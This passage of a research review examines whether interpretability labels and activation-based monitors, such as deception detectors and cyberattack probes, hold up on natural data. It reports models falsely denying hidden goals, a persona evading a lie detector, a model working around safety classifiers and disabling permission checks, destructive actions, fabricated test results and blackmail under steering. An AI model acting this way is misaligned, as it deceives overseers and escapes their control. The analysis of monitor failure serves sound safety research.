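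Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no prompt had asked for. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers about politically sensitive subjects. In every model but the smallest, the detectors separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. These false answers may be the closest thing to natural lies in any of these studies, although the researchers excluded answers that were neither clearly false nor clearly truthful. The false answers also tended to repeat an official position, so the detectors could have relied partly on style.

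Two models gave identical denials of having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely, and a detector told the denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995. Style can't explain this result, because the denials were identical. The detector was a small neural network that read several layers and many tokens, so the result doesn't show that a single "deception direction" exists. Across eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the detector's median AUROC was 0.908. A simpler measure, how inclined the model was to admit an untruthful answer, gave 0.913.

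The eighth model shows how much a label can depend on context. Its developers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 94% of the false denials to business customers. When the prompt identified the user as a free-tier customer, the model made the same denials, but the detector flagged only 2% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may in some sense "believe" that it has no such goal. An auditor who used the detector only on that persona would have concluded that the model was honest.

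Broader data therefore seems to do more than widen the range of staged examples. Performance on one collection of agent tasks was still improving when the training set reached about 153,000 transcripts. But not every kind of added variety helps. When Al Zami and colleagues expanded their role-play from 30 questions to 150, covering more topics, formats and kinds of manipulation, the average AUROC across five test sets fell from 0.899 to 0.881. In the table of persona results, the detector trained on replies to the same prompt did worse than one trained on simple facts in which truth and obedience conflicted, despite having 129,776 training examples.

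New data helps when it separates lying from something that usually accompanies it, but researchers can only separate the things they have thought of. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their data as "largely artificial" and warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. Training on this data corrects some known errors in the label, but researchers need tests on ordinary conversations to find the errors that remain.

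### Good rankings can still miss most lies

A high AUROC can overstate how useful a detector is, because it measures how well the detector ranks examples across all thresholds. A monitor has to use a particular threshold, and if it reads millions of honest replies, that threshold must be strict to limit false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a detector of falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979 but found only 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The detector used one model's activations as that model read transcripts written by another, Gemini, so it could recognise falsification described in the text but could not have measured Gemini's own state.

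In *The Geometry of Lies*, an ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on lies about knowledge, yet it flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that 1% of ordinary replies would exceed. Even when Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code behind a well-known 2025 result, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

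### Emotion directions on natural text

Researchers at Anthropic have checked directions from generated stories on natural text. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions:

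emotion direction = mean activations on that emotion's stories − mean activations over all emotions

They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. They ran the model on a large collection of documents and chats, including a million conversations between real users and chatbots. The passages with the strongest activations illustrated the right emotions. These passages give little evidence about weaker activations, as with the neuron labels discussed earlier, but the stories had not determined which passages would rank highest.

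Controlled prompts addressed part of the style question. In one example, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose changed. The direction for "terrified" was more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a staged test, so this direction affects behaviour as well as responding to text.

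These emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current words, which may be the user's or a fictional character's. A monitor that treated the "desperate" direction as a measure of the assistant's own lasting state would therefore be wrong much of the time.

Sofroniew and colleagues tried and failed to find such a lasting state. They trained a second classifier on generated dialogues in which a character might express an emotion, hide it or talk about something else. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. On natural documents, its strongest activations were very weak and fell on passages with little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Testing on the held-out dialogues could not have revealed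 this, because they had the same quirks.

Persona vectors, which came into use in 2025, are also derived from staged text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows the usual method of combining 20 prompts with five versions of an instruction to be "evil" or show another specified trait. The resulting "evil" direction could represent malice or obedience to an order to act maliciously. Conversations in which a model turned hostile without being told to would help distinguish the two.

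### Detecting cyberattack requests in Gemini

Google DeepMind has put classifiers that read a model's activations into a public product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained these classifiers to recognise when a user asks Gemini for help with a cyberattack. This label is easier to check than "deception" because a specialist can usually judge the request by reading it, without knowing what the model believes.

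They trained most of the classifiers on short prompts and tested them on longer and more varied ones, including prompts from real users with personal details removed. To make long prompts, they surrounded a request with code from public repositories, up to about a million tokens. These are the error rates of two linear probes and of the more complex classifier that the team selected:

| Error | Linear probe, average score | Linear probe, highest moving average | Selected classifier |
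|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| Short harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Long harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% |

The first linear probe missed almost every long attack because it averaged its score over the whole prompt, and a 500-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes less than 0.1% of the tokens in that average. The second probe was also linear and trained on averages, but it scored each prompt by the highest value that a moving average reached. It caught nearly all the long attacks, so the direction evidently still worked on long inputs. It also raised far more false alarms, since the score has many chances to spike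 in a long harmless prompt. How well a label holds can therefore depend on how a monitor combines the scores as well as on the component.

The selected classifier handled length much better but still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised inside a story. The team lowered the overall error rate by sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain classifications to a full language model.

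Real traffic supplied only the harmless prompts, which showed how often the classifiers raise false alarms in ordinary use. Specialists wrote or selected the short attacks, and the long and multi-turn ones were synthetic. The study therefore doesn't show what share of real users' attacks would get past the classifiers. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the classifiers now running in Gemini, so Google DeepMind is in a good position to measure that share.

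### The refusal direction and safety heads

Researchers have also labelled a direction in chat models the "refusal direction" and some attention heads "safety heads", because altering them changes how often a model declines harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues' caution about refusal applies here, since such results are evidence only about the requests tested. A component might recognise harm, help produce the words of a refusal, or do something else that refusing depends on.

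The difficult cases on natural data are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues included such questions, for example how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to look for attacks, wrongly flagged 14% of them, and the selected classifier wrongly flagged 7%. A component that separates blatantly harmful requests from innocent ones might do much worse on these questions, and a developer would have to measure that before relying on its label.

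## What evidence would justify a safety claim about a labelled component?

How much evidence a label needs depends on what people use it for. If a developer uses a "deception" direction to choose which transcripts to read first, a wrong label mostly wastes time. If the developer instead concludes that a model is honest because the direction is inactive, a wrong label could cause them to miss deception.

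### Four uses of a label

| Use | What has to be true | What a wrong label costs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding where to look | Cases with high activity are relevant more often than cases picked at random | Time spent on irrelevant cases |
| Raising an alarm when the component is active | The component is active in most bad cases and few harmless ones | Missed cases and false alarms |
| Changing behaviour by editing the component | The edit changes the behaviour wherever it matters, and changes little else | The behaviour survives, or the model loses other abilities |
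| Inferring from inactivity that the model isn't doing the thing | The model almost never does the thing while the component is inactive | False reassurance |

A label can be little more than a good guess if people only use it to decide where to look, because they will check each case themselves. An alarm based on the component has to work at a fixed threshold, often with nobody checking. For an alarm, the component doesn't have to cause the behaviour, but the two must occur together in deployment. Editing the component to change the behaviour does require a causal link, along with high coverage and a high natural share.

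Joshi and colleagues also argue that different tasks need different evidence. Sorting inputs into two classes only requires a representation in which a linear boundary separates the classes. Steering a model requires finding the right group of directions, and editing a piece of knowledge requires isolating its individual elements.

### What an inactive component can show

The value of silence from a monitor depends mainly on its detection rate, the share of bad cases that raise an alarm:

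odds of bad behaviour after no alarm = odds before × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

When a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate doesn't fire, the odds that the behaviour it detects is present only halve if its detection rate is 50%. They fall by a factor of 20 if the detection rate is 95%, and by a factor of 99 if it is 99%. The effect can also vary with context. The detector that detected 94% of one model's lies to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, detected only 2% of its lies to free-tier customers. When it doesn't fire, the odds of a lie fall by a factor of about 16 for business customers but don't change for free-tier customers.

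Treating a labelled component's inactivity as evidence of honesty also requires the component to be active during nearly all deception. Suppose that 80% of a model's deceptive replies depend on the component, and that other components produce the remaining 20% while it stays inactive. No threshold could then catch more than 80% of the deception, so inactivity would lower the odds of deception by a factor of five at most. A component may also respond to deception that it doesn't help to produce, which would let a monitor catch more, but the developer would have to show that it does.

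No diagnostic score measures coverage, because such scores leave out the inputs on which the model does the same thing without using the component. Even a good estimate of average coverage could mislead, since a component that covers 95% of lies might handle all the careless ones and none of the careful ones.

If we conclude that a behaviour is absent because the labelled component is inactive, we assume that the component is necessary for the behaviour. Causal experiments don't automatically justify this assumption. As Joshi and colleagues point out, an intervention that changes the behaviour doesn't show that the component is necessary for it.

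### Seven tests

These tests run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Fresh data from the same diagnostic task rule out a score that came from noise, or from selecting and measuring the component on the same examples. They can't reveal that the label depends on the template.
2. Several unlike diagnostic tasks rule out explanations that apply to only one of them, such as the wording of an instruction. Five tasks that share a flaw are no better than one.
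3. Random samples of natural data, scored for natural share, rule out the possibility that the labelled function is a small part of what the component does. The work on copy suppression is a good model because it covered the component's whole range of activity.
4. Ablation on natural data, with matched-random controls, rules out a component that merely responds to the function, and damage that any similar component would have caused. It needs several random draws. Because of self-repair, a small effect doesn't prove that the component is unimportant.
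5. Crossing the function with context, as in a factorial design, rules out selectivity that disappears in one of the contexts tested. For a deception label, this means comparing lies with honest answers in short and long conversations, in several languages and under different personas.
6. Cases from the intended deployment rule out differences between users' text and the researcher's natural data that nobody had anticipated. They also show how often the function comes up.
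7. Repeating the tests after retraining rules out a label that was right for an earlier version of the model and is now out of date.

A later test doesn't replace the earlier ones. Deployment data, for example, may contain too few cases of the function to test it. The first two tests are often enough for finding where to look. An alarm depends most on the tests of context and deployment, and an edit also depends on the tests of natural share and ablation. All of these labels need rechecking after the model is retrained.

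To infer from a component's inactivity that the model is not doing what the label describes, a developer needs all seven, plus a search for counterexamples. The search should look for cases in which the model does what the label describes while the component stays inactive, much as Ratan Murty and colleagues looked for exceptions to the label "face area". Finding none is useful evidence only if the search could have found them.

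### How many cases are enough?

Suppose that a monitor catches every one of 300 independent bad cases. If it really missed 1% of such cases, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. With 95% confidence, then, the miss rate is no more than about 1%. The general formula is:

upper limit on the miss rate after no misses in n cases = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. With 300 cases, a single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

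These limits apply only to the distribution the cases came from, and only if the cases are independent. Suppose a researcher makes the 300 cases by filling each of 15 templates with 20 sets of names, and whether the monitor works depends entirely on the template. Then there are only 15 independent cases, and the upper limit is 18%.

False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that one case in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 95% of bad cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million cases:

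| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, or about one in 106. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of all alarms to be true.

A rate of one in 10,000 is realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic's monitoring found these in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. This figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

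Whether one true alarm in 106 is acceptable depends on how the monitor is used. Someone who reads all 10,094 flagged cases will find 95 bad ones, while the same number of randomly chosen cases would contain about one. So the monitor is very good at selecting cases for people to review. But if it stopped tasks automatically, it would interrupt about 105 harmless ones for every bad one.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) warns users that the safeguards on OpenAI's Astra model may flag legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity, and slow, pause or stop it. In some products the user can review a paused action and continue, but for developers using the API, the task stops.

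A second check on the flagged cases can remove most of the false alarms. If it also catches 95% of bad cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the monitor's, nearly half of the remaining alarms are true. Together, the two checks catch about 90% of the bad cases.

### Why rare harms require staged cases

Real traffic contains plenty of harmless conversations, so a developer can measure the false-alarm rate directly. Measuring the detection rate is much harder. If one conversation in 10,000 is bad, collecting 300 bad ones would take about three million conversations. Somebody would also have to identify the bad ones without the monitor's help, because its alarms would leave out the cases it misses. Reading 10,000 randomly chosen conversations would turn up one bad case on average, and none 37% of the time.

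Even very large tests contain few natural cases of a rare harm. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. This is encouraging, and the tasks resemble real use. But the number of flags also depends on how well the monitor detects each model's misbehaviour, and a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would appear only about five times.

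Some harms that a monitor should catch may never have happened, so developers create test cases by writing scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, instructing it to lie, or training a hidden behaviour into it. In one such test, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that these figures come from tests without cyber safeguards and don't describe normal use. The number of tests also limits what Astra's result can rule out, since zero attempts in 100 would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

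### Carrying the result to deployment

A staged result is evidence about deployment only if certain things are the same in both. In causal inference, an effect is *transportable* if applying it in a new setting can be justified after accounting for how that setting differs from the old one. Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted the tools for this. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as claiming more than the method had shown. A common pattern was to state a finding from a single distribution as though it held more widely. They attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable results.

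For a monitor, the accounting can be a weighted average over kinds of bad case:

miss rate in deployment = sum over kinds k of (share of k among real bad cases) × (miss rate for k)

Suppose staged tests show that the monitor misses at most 1% of direct lies. Suppose also that 90% of real lies are direct. The other 10% are of a kind the tests didn't include, so the monitor might miss all of them. The overall miss rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. Testing thousands more direct lies would barely lower this figure. Staging even a few dozen lies of the missing kind would probably help more.

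The formula also assumes that the monitor responds to real cases of each kind as it does to staged ones. Applying the claim to deployment depends on this assumption, which nobody can fully check without real cases.

A component labelled with synthetic tasks may not keep its function on natural data, partly because a model may represent a staged case as a test. Anthropic looked for such representations with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations at one token into a written description. The model was placed in a simulated conversation where it supported an emotionally dependent user over many months. Nothing in the conversation mentioned graders, but one description included the phrase "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". If a model treats staged lies as part of an exercise, a component that responds to them might not respond to real lies.

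Anthropic has also tried to remove this difference. In 2025, it inhibited Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of evaluation awareness (the model's sense that it is being tested) and studied the effects in staged scenarios. This is a sensible way to test the assumption, but it depends on another label, because someone has to show that inhibiting those representations removes the awareness and little else.

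A label may also fail to carry over to another model. Trott proposes five ways components of two models can correspond. They can perform the same function, occupy similar positions, form at a similar stage of training, connect similarly to other components, or have similar patterns in their weights.

Trott compared where and when heads that attend to the preceding token emerged in 36 small models, with nine training runs at each of four sizes. The heads tended to emerge after about two billion tokens of training at every size, but their layer varied, even between runs of the same size. A developer who trains such a model again can therefore expect a similar head, but will have to search for it. Trott thinks a shared function is probably the only strictly necessary correspondence between heads in different models, so the developer would still need to test what the new head does, even if its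 timing or position is similar.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, bases part of its case for Claude Opus 4.6 on the model's similarity to Claude Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without any sign of a coherent hidden goal. Anthropic adds that this reasoning can't show in advance that all future models will be safe, because it depends on how similar the two models are in training and capability.

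A claim about a monitor should state the model version, the threshold, and how many cases of each kind the developer tested. It should also list the kinds the developer thought of but didn't test.

### Is a useful label enough?

Some researchers think a label only has to be useful. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view that Nanda and others proposed in 2025. Under this version, researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to their real goal, and judge a method by its results on those tasks. Measures of how well the method describes the model's insides would matter less.

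This seems right for deciding where to look, since a label that leads people to important cases is useful even if it describes the component badly. It could also be right for an alarm that a developer has tested on thousands of random cases from deployment, because that test measures how well the alarm works in deployment, whatever the component computes.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the first and fail on the second. They point to linear probes trained on sparse features, which did worse when the data changed. Their argument is strongest when nobody can sample the cases that matter, as with rare harms, because the developer then needs a reason to expect the label to hold. But they accept that extensive testing partly addresses the problem, and say that no one has yet tested whether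 their framework can predict failures.

### Can a known mechanism predict behaviour on new inputs?

There is some evidence that knowing the mechanism helps. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after a change in the prompts. They used five tasks, including indirect object identification. In that task, a key internal variable is whether the right name came first or second. Their best method works like this:

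1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activations for this variable.
2. Insert them into several other prompts, with different names, that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Check how often the model now gives the name in the position that the inserted variable indicates.

If it usually does, the mechanism seems to be working on the new prompt, and the method predicts a correct answer. Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with a linear probe on the last token of the prompt. These are the AUROCs for four of the ten changes, using the best version of the confidence score and of the new method in each case:

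| Task and change | Confidence | Linear probe | Mechanism check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Is a price within a range? Different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The mechanism check did best on eight of the ten changes. Its lead was small on the last two tasks in the table, where researchers know only part of the mechanism. The check also requires a way to recognise a correct answer. A version without this information scored 0.624 on the currency change and 0.655 on the reworded instruction, no better than confidence.

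These results support testing the mechanism on every input rather than finding it once and assuming it works everywhere. A monitor could do the same, which would require running the model several more times per input. But the prompts came from known tasks with definite answers, and nobody has a comparable account of how a model deceives.

Some representations in earlier layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right. Huang and colleagues think the model probably computes them easily whether its answer is right or wrong. A component can therefore be important to a behaviour even if its activity doesn't predict whether the behaviour will go well.

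*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test now under way, a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will still solve altered versions of it. In a trial with one eight-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier using the model's activations was right 58% of the time and one using the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The results varied a lot between subsets of the data, so the gap between the two classifiers is uncertain. The results don't contradict Huang and colleagues, because neither classifier identifies a mechanism, but they suggest that it's hard to predict from a model's activations alone whether its reasoning on difficult problems is reliable.

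### Internal evidence in published safety cases

AI developers currently treat interpretability as one layer of evidence among several. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations. The argument combines three claims:

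- Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce such goals.
- An assessment that included simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring and outside testing found no evidence of them.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment.

Anthropic considers none of these sufficient alone. The interpretability work was also modest. Anthropic says in the model's system card that it "experimented with" several methods, including sparse features, as practical tools.

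Evidence with an unknown miss rate can reasonably serve as one layer among several. Adding layers helps to the extent that they fail on different cases. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of bad cases together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same cases. Anthropic also says its safety case is weaker against a model that misbehaves only in certain contexts, because that part of the case depends more on which scenarios it tested.

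In the September 2026 system card, a Claude-based investigator used a natural language autoencoder to look for differences between what the model represented internally and what it wrote. In one coding session, the model reported that one of its two strategies "wins decisively" in its tests, although it could not run code. According to descriptions of its activations, it had never run the experiment and was inventing one. The session itself showed that the report was false, but only this internal evidence suggested that the model represented it as false.

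Anthropic mainly used internal evidence to find and understand interesting cases. It applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the results don't show how often the model behaves like this in general. Humans reviewed the flagged behaviours, but the card gives no error rate for the descriptions or estimate of how many cases they miss. All the activations came from an early snapshot, so the findings may not hold for the released model. Anthropic's conclusion that none of the behaviours indicates a significant misalignment concern is fair for the cases it found, but the analysis can't rule out worse ones.

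Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. This is a reverse inference like those Poldrack criticised in brain imaging. To support it, Anthropic would need to know how often the same internal signs appear when the model takes risky actions that the user has allowed.

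Another weakness of written descriptions of activations is that the model writing them can make things up. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods behind the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, notes this risk and says that consistent mentions of a concept at several positions count as solid evidence. Consistency makes a random error less likely, but it doesn't rule out a systematic one, such as a tendency to describe any unusual conversation as a test.

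OpenAI uses internal evidence more directly, with classifiers that read GPT-5.6's activations to detect attempts to use the model for cyberattacks. These work alongside the model's own refusals, other classifiers and later investigation of suspicious accounts. OpenAI also has monitors that check Astra's written reasoning and actions and can stop a task, but it says these can't replace good alignment as models become more capable.

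Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave an internal team and METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to more evidence than it published. Both agreed with its assessment of the risk level but raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

Later evidence can also change the conclusion. The *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the overall risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". By September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low instead of very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which were evidence about its models' behaviour rather than their components.
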